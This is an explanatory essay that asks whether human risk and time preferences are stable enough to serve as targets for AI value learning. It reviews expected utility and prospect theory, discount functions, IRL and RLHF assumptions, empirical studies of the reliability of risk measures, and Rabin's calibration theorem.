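# Are human risk and time preferences stable enough to serve as value learning targets?

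## What does a value learner assume about human preferences?

Value learning is the part of AI research that tries to infer what people want from what they do or say, so that an AI system can pursue it. It is appealing because people find it hard to write down their aims in a form a machine can follow, but their choices reveal a good deal about them. An assistant that manages someone's pension, for instance, has to know how much risk the saver will accept and how much the saver minds waiting. Economists call these risk preferences and time preferences, and they have exact theories and decades of measurements of both. That makes these preferences a good way to test the assumption, behind most value learning, that a person has stable preferences for an algorithm to learn.

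### Risk

The standard theory of choice under risk is expected utility theory. It assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average utility. Suppose a person owns $100 and can toss a coin that adds $44 on heads and nothing on tails. If this person's utility is the square root of their wealth, heads gives √144 = 12 and tails gives √100 = 10, so the toss has an expected utility of 11. Owning $121 for certain also has a utility of 11, so this person values a sure gain of $21 exactly as much as the toss. Economists call the $21 the certainty equivalent. It is $1 less than the average payout of $22, and this difference measures the person's aversion to this particular risk.

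Multiplying the utilities 10, 11 and 12 by five and adding seven leaves the certainty equivalent at $21. Choices therefore determine utility only up to its scale and zero point, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences over gambles meet four consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. The theorem concerns one set of preferences and doesn't establish whether the same function will still describe the person next year.

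In the example, all the caution comes from the bend in the square-root curve: an extra dollar adds less utility the more the person already has. Economists usually describe this curvature with a single parameter, ρ, in a form with the name constant relative risk aversion:

u(w) = w^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ), or log w when ρ = 1

Here w is wealth. Doubling a person's wealth divides the value of an extra dollar by 2^ρ. At ρ = 1 the dollar is worth half as much, and at ρ = 0 it is worth the same, which means the person is not risk averse. The square root corresponds to ρ = ½. An algorithm that uses this form estimates one number per person.

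People depart from expected utility theory in regular ways, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to model these departures. It values outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what the person has now, instead of as levels of wealth. It gives a loss more weight than a gain of the same size (loss aversion), so someone who counts losses double will refuse a coin toss to win $15 or lose $10. It also replaces stated probabilities with decision weights, which are typically too high for small probabilities. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, say that prospect theory models patterns such as loss aversion and misjudged probabilities better than the standard theory does. A value learner that uses prospect theory has to estimate more unknowns, including a loss weight, a probability weighting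 curve, and a reference point that nobody observes directly.

### Delay

A discount function gives the weight of a reward that is t periods away. Exponential discounting uses γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, each additional period of delay reduces the reward's weight by a tenth, whether the delay begins today or in ten years. Hyperbolic discounting uses 1/(1+kt), which falls steeply at first and then levels off. With k = 1, the first period of delay halves the weight, while the tenth reduces it by only about 9%. The beta-delta form isolates present bias, the extra weight on what happens now. It gives immediate rewards a weight of 1 and every later reward a weight of βδ^t, with β below 1, so β reduces all delayed rewards by the same proportion and δ discounts them exponentially. The economists Ericson and Laibson treat present bias as a special case of "present-focused preferences",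 a larger class of models that favour the present.

These discount functions differ in whether they allow a person to abandon a plan when the time comes to act. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of a gym. Buying a membership costs 1 unit, exercising one period later costs 16, and the benefit a period after that is worth 30. To a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than staying at home, so this person buys the membership. When the time comes to exercise, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. A beta-delta discounter with β = ½ and δ = 1 does the same. Only exponential discounting is time consistent, meaning that it rules out such reversals for every possible sequence of rewards. The hyperbolic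 discounter's k was 1 throughout, so a person with a perfectly stable discount function can still abandon plans.

### Learning from actions and from comparisons

Value learning uses these theories in reverse, to infer preferences from choices. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a person's actions in some environment and infers a reward function, a score for each step, that would explain those actions. To do this, it must assume a behavioural model, a rule for how rewards lead to actions, and invert it. The most common model is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(α × expected utility). At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and at large α they almost always choose the best option. With α = 1 and two options one unit of utility apart, the person picks the better one 73% of the time.

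A value learner assumes that one reward function and one behavioural model can account for everything the person does during the observation period. It treats behaviour that fits neither as noise. Skalse and Abate report that most IRL work also assumes that the person discounts exponentially. Under that assumption, the gym-goer who buys a membership and then goes home must either like having a membership for its own sake or have bought it by mistake. Both readings are wrong about this person, and even unlimited data of this kind may not expose the error.

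Developers of chatbots mostly collect judgements instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator reads a prompt and two or more responses and marks which is better. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response a score, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out the usual link between scores and choices, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

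P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) is the score of response A to the prompt. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the recorded choices. This is the Boltzmann rule again, with two options and α set to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the scores, like utilities, have no natural zero. The chance of preferring A is 50% when the two scores are equal and 88% when A's score is higher by two.

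The score depends only on the prompt and the response, not on the date, the annotator's mood or the wording of the instructions. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write the reward function as R_θ, where θ stands for everything in a person's state of mind that affects the evaluation, including beliefs and emotions. Standard methods omit θ. On one interpretation of reward modelling, this means learning the person's initial reward function and continuing to optimise it even if what they want changes.

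In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say RLHF assumes that the annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining answers recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. They accept that these assumptions hold reasonably well when one response is clearly better than the other, but doubt them for questions about harm, politics or appropriate advice, where an annotator may have had no settled view before being asked.

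These methods don't require people to give the same answer every time. An annotator who picks A over B in three contexts out of four has, as Ghafouri and colleagues grant, a weak preference that may be worth training on, and the Bradley-Terry model converts it into a score difference of about 1.1. But the methods do need errors to vary randomly around a fixed centre. If answers change with the wording of the instructions, collecting more of them under the same wording gives a more precise estimate of how people respond to that wording, which may differ from what they prefer.

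### How common the assumption is

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) surveys how alignment research treats human values. The team gathered papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential works on alignment and kept the 94 in which values were a central concern. Two team members then scored each paper against a questionnaire. About 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% started from principles. The reviewers also found that 90% treated values as measurable and 87% used some form of utility maximisation.

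The finding that 53% of papers treated values as static deserves little weight. The raters agreed on this item only 51% of the time, and the questionnaire classed a paper as static if it did not explain how values change, so papers that never raised the matter were counted with those that took a position. The figure for preferences is more reliable, since the raters agreed on about 86% of those judgements. However, the sampling probably inflates it, because three of the four starting works are about training on human preferences or feedback, and the papers that cite them will tend to share that focus.

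The methods are better evidence than the head count. Tan and colleagues observe that IRL, RLHF and direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, all represent human preferences by a reward or utility function. They argue that treating this function as the alignment target assumes that preferences never change, rank every pair of options, and do not depend on context or other people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that if people form their preferences partly in conversation with an AI system, the system helps generate the signal that its developers train it to satisfy.

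### Four meanings of "stable"

Researchers use the word for several different properties, and a preference can have one of them and lack the rest.

A preference is stable over time if the same person gives the same answer to the same question at a later date. The usual measure is test-retest reliability, most often a correlation between two sittings. This correlation can be high even if everyone grows more cautious with age, because, as Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018) explain in *Risk Preference*, it captures whether people keep their rank order. Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, finds that neoclassical economics assumes perfect stability, whereas psychologists require only that the ranking be well preserved and allow the level to change. The economists' standard is the relevant one for value learning, because a pension assistant cannot work out how much to put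 into shares just from the fact that its client is still bolder than most other savers.

Stability across elicitation methods means that different ways of measuring a preference agree. A researcher can ask someone to choose between two gambles, to name a selling price for each, or to rate their own willingness to take risks. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* uses the term "procedure invariance" for agreement between equivalent methods. For example, someone who picks gamble A over gamble B should also put the higher price on A.

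Preferences must also stay the same across equivalent descriptions of the options, a requirement called description invariance. A 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate are the same fact, so a patient's decision should not depend on which one the surgeon mentions. Slovic points out that without both kinds of invariance, no utility function can represent a person's preferences. Failures of invariance are therefore more damaging to a value learner than slow drift over the years, because a utility function can still represent drifting preferences at any given moment.

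Stability across contexts is a looser demand. It means that an attitude carries over from money to health or mountaineering, or from a calm afternoon to a stressful one. Mata and colleagues frame part of this as the question of whether risk preference is one general trait or several, each specific to an area of life. Variation across contexts need not be a defect, since someone can sensibly gamble with $20 and refuse to gamble with a kidney, but it limits how a learner can use data from a single setting. Deciding whether two choices differ in context or only in wording also depends partly on a judgement about what the person has reason to care about, which choice data alone do not supply.

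### Three views of what there is to learn

When measurements disagree, researchers have to decide what the disagreement means. Slovic quotes a comparison by Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler with three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, like people who report a real value with some bias. The second calls them as they are, like people who know their values directly. The third says they are nothing until he calls them, like people who form their values as they answer. A slightly different distinction, between preferences that respond to the situation and preferences that the question creates, is more useful for value learning.

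On the fixed-parameter view, each person has a lasting risk attitude and discount rate, and variation between measurements is mostly noise. If so, a learner should estimate one risk attitude and one discount rate per person, using enough choices for the noise to average out.

On the context-dependent view, preferences are stable once the description of the situation includes the features that affect choices, such as the reference point or the person's current state, so a learner should look for those features and estimate how choices vary with them.

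On the constructed-preference view, people form many of their preferences only when a question prompts them to, and the question shapes the preference they form. A learner should try to find out how people arrive at their answers and when different questions lead them to the same answer.

The best-known defence of fixed preferences is closer to the context-dependent view than its reputation suggests. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, there this year and next year and the same for everybody. They traced apparent changes of taste to hidden changes in prices and incomes. On their account, someone who listens to more and more good music keeps the same tastes but becomes a more skilled listener, and so gets more out of each hour. Accumulated skill explains the change in behaviour, as context does in the context-dependent view.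 They add in a footnote that stable preferences, applied consistently, imply a discount rate of zero, which rules out the kind of personal discount rate that the fixed-parameter view describes.

Stigler and Becker conceded that their thesis cannot be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness. That standard is reasonable for a research programme but a problem for a learning algorithm, because an inventive modeller can nearly always find a hidden variable that makes past choices look consistent. A context-dependent model is credible when its author names the relevant features beforehand and the model then predicts new choices. Similarly, the constructed-preference view predicts that answers will vary, so its proponents must specify which changes to the question will shift the answers, and in which direction.

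## Does a person's measured attitude to risk stay the same?

If each person has one lasting attitude to risk, as the fixed-parameter view holds, two good measurements of it should agree, apart from noise, whether they use different tasks or the same task a year apart. Psychologists and economists have made both comparisons with thousands of people. The results depend a great deal on whether the researchers watch people gamble or ask them about themselves.

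### Six tasks with real money

*The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) compared six risk-taking tasks in 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36, who each spent a day in a laboratory in Basel or Berlin. Four of the tasks asked for choices between gambles, and the other two were games. In the balloon game, each pump earned a point, but any pump could burst the balloon, and participants then lost the points from that balloon. In the card game, participants won money for each card they turned over until they stopped or turned over a card that cost them money. Everyone started with a bonus of €10 or 15 Swiss francs, which they could double or lose depending on their choices.

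The team classed people as risk averse in a task if they took fewer risks than someone who always maximises the average payout, and as risk seeking if they took more. Everybody was risk averse in the balloon game but only 21% were in the card game, so at most 21% could be classed the same way in all six tasks. The actual figure was 13%. It was 9% when the researchers shuffled the results so that each simulated participant had scores from six different people.

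Even if some tasks make everyone take more risks, a person could still take more risks than other people in every task. The rank correlations between tasks were all positive, but they ranged from 0.06 to 0.34. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.34 means that, of two participants picked at random, the one who took more risks in one task will also take more in the other a little over 60% of the time. At a correlation of 0.06, the figure is 52%, barely better than chance.

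Counting risky choices is a crude measure, so Pedroni and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to three of the tasks and checked whether its parameters were stable. In two lottery tasks, the typical participant gave a loss 1.36 and 1.64 times the weight of an equal gain, which is ordinary loss aversion. In the card game the figure was 0.43, so the same people appeared to mind a loss less than half as much as they enjoyed an equal gain. Individual estimates hardly correlated between tasks. The team also tested whether prospect theory, expected utility theory or random choice described each person best, and only 17% of participants had the same best model in all three tasks. For the other 83%, a value learner that assigns each person a single behavioural model would have the wrong one in at least one task.

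Adjusting for numeracy, learning during the balloon game and measurement error changed the results little. Pedroni and colleagues conclude that people may construct their risk preferences when a task requires them. But they think it is too early to rule out a lasting preference, because every correlation was positive and survey questions might measure something that the tasks don't.

### Asking people about themselves

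Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, examined that possibility by giving 39 measures to the same 1,507 people. Twenty-two measures came from questionnaires about willingness to take risks and related traits such as thrill-seeking, nine from behavioural tasks, and eight from reports of actual risky activities such as smoking and gambling. Six months later, 109 of the participants completed all the measures again.

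Survey answers had an average retest correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.46 for behavioural tasks. The two kinds of measure were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06. In this sample, surveys also correlated more strongly with risky activities outside the laboratory, averaging 0.13 compared with 0.03 for the tasks. Some of that difference may arise because participants reported their own activities, so both measures were self-reports. The result contrasts with the view of many economists, who distrust surveys because the answers have no financial consequences and prefer tasks in which people stand to lose money.

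To find out what the measures had in common, the team extracted a general factor of risk preference, R, much as psychologists extract a general factor of intelligence from mental tests. In their model, each score depends on R, which can affect every measure, on seven narrower factors such as financial or recreational risk-taking, and on a remainder specific to that measure. The eight factors explained 31% of the variation in scores. R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total.

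R had a retest correlation of 0.85, higher than all but one of the other measures and factors. This is the best single piece of evidence that people have a lasting attitude to risk. But R accounted for little or none of the variation in the behavioural tasks, and when the team applied a stricter rule for including measures, none of the 13 that remained was a behavioural task. R therefore reflects a stable pattern in how people describe themselves and their habits, which may differ from how they choose between gambles. The stability estimate also comes from 109 young adults retested after half a year, a short interval for personality research.

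Much longer records exist in household panels, which put the same questions to the same people for years. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 33 panels with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. They used a model that separates noise from real change:

retest correlation after t years = reliability × [1 − c × (1 − s^t)]

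Here reliability is the correlation expected if people repeated the measure immediately, c is the share of the remaining differences between people that can change, and s sets how slowly the change happens. With a reliability of 0.6, c = 0.4 and s = 0.8, the retest correlation is 0.6 at first and 0.44 after five years, and it never falls below 0.36.

The table compares the averages from the meta-analysis with those from Basel and Berlin. "Agreement" is the average correlation between different measures of the same kind.

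| Kind of measure | Retest after six months, Basel and Berlin | Reliability, panels | Agreement, Basel and Berlin | Agreement, panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions on willingness | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Reports of risky activities | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The average correlation was 0.17 across all pairs of measures in the panels, and about 0.1 or less between different kinds of measure. Reliability was 0.91 for reports of smoking but 0.18 for reports of unethical behaviour, and among tasks it ranged from 0.21 for insurance to 0.33 for investment.

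The low figure for tasks reflects measurement noise more than real change in people's attitudes to risk. Bagaïni and colleagues found similar patterns of long-term change in all three kinds of measure, but the tasks stood out because their results would agree poorly even with an immediate repeat. The evidence on tasks is thin, however, since they supplied only 1,674 of the 74,264 retest correlations, mostly over short intervals.

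*Measuring Risk Preference* (Bagaïni, 2023), the dissertation behind the meta-analysis, looked at how average answers change with age, which retest correlations don't capture. People report less willingness to take risks as they get older, but behavioural tasks don't show the decline that most theories predict. Answers can also change much faster. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) followed 2,266 people and found that their risk aversion shifted from day to day along with COVID-19 hospital admissions.

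*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty preference measures* (2025) cites two rules of thumb for judging such numbers. A measure should correlate at about 0.8 with a repeat one or two weeks later, and two measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or more. R meets the first standard even after six months. Behavioural tasks, on average, fall well below both.

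### The case for a fixed attitude behind the noise

Someone who believes in fixed risk attitudes can accept all these numbers and blame the instruments. Random error in two measures lowers the correlation between them, even when both measure exactly the same thing. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true scores, the size of the effect is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

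If two tasks measure the same attitude, so that their true correlation is 1, but each has a reliability of only 0.25, their observed correlation will be 0.25. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that they measure different things. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, if two tasks with reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.32 correlate at 0.20, the corrected correlation is 0.20 / √(0.50 × 0.32) = 0.50.

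The six tasks appear to agree more closely after the correction. If the average six-month retest correlation of 0.46 is used as the reliability of every task, the highest correlation between tasks rises from 0.34 to 0.74, but the lowest rises only from 0.06 to 0.13. This correction is generous because it treats any real change in attitude over the six months as noise.

Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, avoid that problem by measuring each attitude twice in close succession. Their method, "obviously related instrumental variables" (ORIV), treats each answer as the true attitude plus an error. It assumes that the errors in the two answers are unrelated, so anything the answers have in common must come from the attitude. The method uses the first answer to predict the second, which removes the second answer's error, then does the same in reverse and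 combines the results. Researchers therefore don't need a separate estimate of reliability, and they use all the data.

Gillen and colleagues applied the method to students at Caltech, using an investment task, a choice among gambles, a list of choices between a gamble and sure amounts, and a survey question. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), summarising the results in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, report that across 819 students, correlations between the four measures ranged from 0.13 to 0.47 before correcting for measurement error and from 0.19 to 0.71 afterwards. Gillen and colleagues warn that researchers who ignore measurement error may report "new" phenomena that are not actually new. Measurement error could partly explain the puzzle of inconsistent risk preferences.

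Bokern and colleagues repeated the exercise with 4,282 Dutch adults, a much more varied group. Correlations among four tasks with money at stake rose from 0.20–0.45 to 0.30–0.88, and those among survey questions rose from 0.35–0.62 to 0.53–0.94.

These results make a serious case for the fixed-parameter view. Psychologists accept that people differ in intelligence even though a single test answer measures it poorly, and they deal with the error by asking many questions. If a choice between gambles is likewise a noisy measure of a lasting attitude, a value learner has an advantage over any laboratory, because it may observe thousands of choices by the same person and the random errors would average out.

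### What noise leaves unexplained

The correction removes only the errors that differ between the two answers. If the layout of a price list (a table with a choice between two options in each row) leads someone to switch options near the middle, it will do so both times, and that habit will be counted as part of the person's attitude. Two surveys that Bokern and colleagues review suggest that such effects are large. Galizzi and colleagues (2016) gave 661 people in Britain two price lists with different stakes, and the results correlated at 0.67. Different types of task in the same survey correlated at only 0.12 to 0.19. Even after correction, assuming every task has a reliability of 0.67, these correlations are at most 0.28. Menkhoff and Sakha (2017) found a similar contrast in 760 rural households in Thailand, where two versions of one task correlated at 0.44 and different tasks correlated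 at 0.03 to 0.10.

How much agreement the correction recovers also depends on which tasks are included. In the panels, behavioural tasks had an average correlation of 0.20 and an average reliability of 0.25, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.80. The same calculation for Basel and Berlin gives 0.08 / 0.46, or 0.17. Both results are rough. Uncertainty about the panels' reliability alone allows their corrected correlation to be anything from 0.59 to an impossible 1.18, and Frey and colleagues cite advice to correct only measures with a reliability of at least 0.7. A plausible reason for the difference is that nearly all the panels' tasks are about money (investment, gambling or insurance), while the Basel and Berlin tasks involve lotteries, balloons, cards and a test of reactions in traffic. Similar tasks may well share an attitude that noise obscures, but a general attitude to risk should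 also show up in dissimilar tasks.

Bagaïni and colleagues tested more directly whether measures disagree mainly because they are unreliable. If so, pairs of reliable measures should agree much better than pairs of unreliable ones. But reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in agreement between pairs. Whether two measures were of the same kind accounted for 7.5%, and whether they concerned the same area of life accounted for 11.2%.

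Frey and colleagues still found the gap between surveys and tasks after adjusting every correlation for reliability. In the Dutch data, corrected correlations between survey questions and tasks ranged from 0.11 to 0.39, far below those among survey questions alone. So the tasks mostly measure something other than whatever lasting attitude the surveys measure.

### Do people notice?

Correlations can mislead because two tasks can rank people identically and still imply different amounts of risk aversion. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, therefore compared the implied amounts. They gave 198 students in Innsbruck four tasks in random order. In one, students collected boxes worth 50 cents each, but a "bomb" in one of the boxes could destroy everything. In another, they chose between a gamble and a series of sure amounts. In a third, they chose between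 gambles in ten pairs, and in the fourth, they picked one of six gambles.

Each answer is compatible with a range of values for ρ, the measure of utility curvature. Holzmeister and Stefan counted a student's answers to two tasks as consistent if the ranges overlapped. Students were consistent on an average of 2.8 of the 6 possible pairs of tasks, compared with 1.3 for simulated students who chose at random.

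The authors then simulated students by drawing each of their four choices independently from the choices real students had made in that task. The resulting scores looked much like the real ones. A third simulation, which gave each student a fixed ρ and added random noise in each task, produced far more consistency than the real students showed.

Neither comparison settles the matter. The students' choices in different tasks correlated at 0.22 to 0.37, whereas independent choices would have an average correlation of zero, so the choices were related in a way that counting overlapping ranges is too coarse to detect. The simulation with lasting attitudes also used relatively little noise. Its random variation within a person was as large as the variation between people, which implies a reliability of about 0.5, twice what the meta-analysis found for behavioural tasks. More noise would have made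 the simulated choices less consistent.

The average estimates are harder to explain if each person's risk parameter is fixed, since random errors should largely cancel out over 198 people. The same students, on the same day, had an average ρ of 0.39 for the menu of six gambles, 0.60 for the ten pairs, 0.63 for the boxes and 0.84 for the choices against sure amounts. If the utility function is applied to the prize alone, as in these estimates, a coin toss that pays €10 or €100 is worth about €46 for certain at ρ = 0.39 and about €35 at ρ = 0.84.

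After each task, the students rated how risky their decision had been on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they gave higher ratings in the tasks where they had taken more risk. The estimated ρ was 0.13 lower for each point a student's rating was above their own average. Students who understood the tasks better or scored higher on numeracy were no more consistent than the rest. Holzmeister and Stefan conclude that people deliberately take different amounts of risk, so the variation shouldn't be dismissed as inconsistent. They argue that calling it inconsistent requires assuming both that preferences are stable and that the four methods measure the same preference, and that neither assumption can be tested without assuming the other.

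The ratings are weaker evidence of deliberate choice than this suggests. They show that people can tell a bold decision from a cautious one just after making it. But nobody showed the students what their four choices implied about ρ or asked whether they wanted to revise any of them, so we don't know whether they noticed a conflict between their choices or would have cared about one. This matters because a value learner could treat the differences as errors if the students wanted to correct them, but if they stood by all four choices, averaging the implied values of ρ would produce one that fits none of the tasks.

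### Ranks, scores and predictions

A learner that only needs to rank people can do so fairly well with a broad set of questions about attitudes and habits. At R's retest correlation of 0.85, the bolder of two people will still be bolder six months later about 82% of the time. That may be enough for a bank to offer its riskiest funds to its least cautious customers, but not to decide how much each of them should invest.

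A survey score can also predict some of what people do. Bokern and colleagues linked their participants' answers to official Dutch records of savings, investments, debt and self-employment, and to survey reports of how closely they followed COVID-19 advice. Each survey measure was related to at least six of the seven behaviours, and each task to at most three. After correcting for noise, the researchers found that people one standard deviation more willing to take financial risks were 11 percentage points more likely to hold investments, compared with a base rate of about 30%. Some investors may call themselves risk-takers because they already own shares, which would make the score less useful for advising someone who has never invested.

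A pension assistant cannot directly convert a score of 7 out of 10 into a split between stocks and bonds, because the score has no unit. The assistant could look up what people with the same score tend to choose, but this would be an estimate for the group, and any one client's choice could be far from it.

A learner needs something like ρ to predict a particular person's next choice, and the evidence supports a narrower use of such estimates. An estimate from one price list predicts the same person's answers to another price list fairly well, but it is much less useful for predicting their choices in a menu of gambles or a balloon task. An assistant that learns from thousands of choices between gambles and sure amounts may become very confident that its client values the coin toss at €35, when a menu of gambles would have made it equally confident in €46. More data in either format would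 not reveal which figure, if either, should guide decisions about the client's pension. Developers therefore need to collect choices that resemble the decisions the system will make, and to test the resulting ρ on choices in a format not used to estimate it.

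## What does refusing a small bet say about a person's utility function?

Small bets are the cheapest evidence about a person's attitude to risk, and most experiments rely on them. A pension assistant that learned from such bets would have to extrapolate to decisions about a client's life savings. Under expected utility theory, someone who refuses a small favourable bet must have a concave utility function, and the assistant could extend that curve to larger sums. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, Rabin (2000) proved that extrapolating this way from ordinary caution over small sums predicts absurd caution over large ones.

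### From one refusal to many

Suppose someone with wealth w refuses a coin toss that costs $100 on tails and pays $110 on heads. The toss is worth $5 on average, so a person who cared only about the average would accept it. If the person maximises the expected utility of wealth, the refusal means that

½u(w + 110) + ½u(w − 100) ≤ u(w)

which rearranges to

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100)

The next $110 would add no more utility than the last $100 does. So a dollar in the next $110 is worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as a dollar in the last $100, a drop of at least 9% within a $210 range of wealth.

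A single refusal gives no information about the utility curve outside that $210 range. Rabin therefore also assumes that the person would refuse the same bet at every level of wealth, and that an extra dollar never becomes more valuable as wealth grows. We can call the utility of the $100 at stake one unit.

The first $110 of winnings is worth at most one unit. Someone who already had that $110 would refuse the bet too, so the second $110 is worth no more than the $100 just below it. That $100 is the upper part of the first $110 and carries at most 10/11 of its utility. The second $110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 of a unit, the third at most (10/11)², and so on. The total for an unlimited prize is at most

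1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units

Losses compound in the other direction. The first $100 costs one unit, and the second costs at least as much, because dollars are worth no less to a poorer person. After losing $200 the person would still refuse the bet, so the third $100 must cost at least as much as a gain of $110 would add at that point. Each dollar of that gain is worth at least as much as a dollar of the original $100, which puts the cost of the third $100 at 1.1 units or more. The minimum rises by a tenth with every further $200, so a loss of $1,000 costs at least

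2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) = 12.2 units

Since 12.2 is more than 11, the person will refuse a coin toss that costs $1,000 on tails, even if it pays a billion dollars on heads.

Rabin tabulated the results for several small bets. Each column of the table below describes a person who always refuses to risk $100 for the gain at the top. The entries show how large a gain that person must also refuse in a coin toss with a bigger loss.

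| Loss in the bigger bet | Refuses $101 | Refuses $105 | Refuses $110 | Refuses $125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $400 | $420 | $550 | $1,250 |
| $800 | $800 | $1,050 | $2,090 | any gain |
| $1,000 | $1,010 | $1,570 | any gain | any gain |
| $2,000 | $2,320 | any gain | any gain | any gain |
| $10,000 | any gain | any gain | any gain | any gain |

The person in the $101 column turns down a bet worth only 50 cents on average, which hardly seems cautious, yet would not risk $10,000 for any sum of money. *What can we infer about someone who rejects a 50:50 bet* (Collins, 2019) found errors in Rabin's printed formulas, but the corrected formulas still give his results.

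### What a fitted curve predicts

A learner would normally fit a curve with one parameter instead of working with bounds. A common choice is u(x) = −exp(−ax), which has constant absolute risk aversion: the person accepts the same bets whether rich or poor. If a client is exactly indifferent to the $100/$110 bet, then

exp(100a) + exp(−110a) = 2

and a is about 0.00091. This curve has a ceiling, because −exp(−ax) gets closer to zero as x grows but never reaches it. Measured from the client's current wealth, refusing a bet gives a utility of −1. A coin toss with a loss of L and an unlimited prize gives at most −½exp(aL), which is worse than −1 once L exceeds ln 2 / a, or about $763. The fitted client will therefore not risk $764 for any prize. The predictions become strange even before that point. The client needs a gain of $942 to risk $500, about $2,420 to risk $700, and about $4,130 to risk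 $750.

Constant relative risk aversion, the form with the parameter ρ, does no better. For a client with $100,000 who is indifferent to the same bet, ρ is about 91. The Innsbruck estimates were far lower, but they came from applying the curve to the prize alone. At ρ = 91, the client will not risk $770 for any prize, however large. This prediction doesn't need Rabin's assumption that the client refuses the small bet at every level of wealth, since the same client would accept the $100/$110 bet after inheriting another $100,000. It comes from the formula, which the learner used to infer the whole curve from one choice at one level of wealth.

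A utility curve that fits sensible choices about large bets wrongly predicts that people will accept the small one. With log utility (ρ = 1) and $100,000 in wealth, a person will risk $10,000 for a gain above $11,111 and $50,000 for a gain above $100,000, but will risk $100 for any gain above $100.10. Collins calculates that someone with log utility refuses the $100/$110 bet only if their total wealth is below $1,100. No value of ρ predicts both that people refuse the small bet and that they choose reasonably on large ones, so a learner with plenty of data on both would settle on a compromise that describes neither.

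### Does anyone refuse at every level of wealth?

Collins objects that the absurd results come from the unrealistic assumption that a person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth. Such a person's utility function must have an upper limit, whereas most evidence suggests that people take larger risks as they get richer. If the person would accept the bet once they were rich enough, the bounds stop compounding.

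However, they may compound far enough before that. Rabin's weaker version of the theorem assumes that a person refuses the $100/$110 bet only when their wealth is below $300,000. At $290,000, this person turns down a coin toss to lose $2,000 or gain $12 million. Collins shows that the refusals need to cover only about $10,000 of wealth, wherever that range starts. Someone with $1,000 who refuses the small bet at every level of wealth up to $11,000 may refuse to risk the whole $1,000 for $718,190. Refusing to risk everything one has is less absurd, but the same calculation applies to someone with $290,000 who refuses the small bet up to $300,000.

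Some economists doubted that a reasonable person would refuse the bet over a wealth range of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, also narrowed the range. If a person refuses the bet across a $20,000 range of wealth, then at the bottom of that range they will not risk $3,450 on a coin toss for $10 million, or pay four cents for a 1-in-100,000 chance of $10 million. If the range is $30,000, a person at the top of it turns down a gamble with a 1,699-in-1,700 chance of winning $1 million and a 1-in-1,700 chance of losing $30,000.

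Experimenters can't make the same person poor one day and rich the next, but they can test whether people refuse over such a range by adding money to both options. In *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017) gave 590 students in Atlanta 28 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with a slightly higher average payoff. In one, the student could take $15 or toss a coin for $7 or $25. In another, the options were $135 or a toss for $127 or $145. Both gambles put $8 at risk for a gain of $10. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the probability of choosing the sure amount was 68% when it was $15 and 33% when it was $135. They conclude that the assumption behind the theorem is false for these students.

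If that conclusion is right, the theorem doesn't count against expected utility theory, but the theory has trouble explaining the result. If the students judged the bets by their total wealth, an extra $120 should have made little difference. For someone with log utility and $1,000 in the bank, it would reduce absolute risk aversion by about a tenth. The large change Harrison and colleagues found suggests that the students judged the bets almost entirely by the money on the screen.

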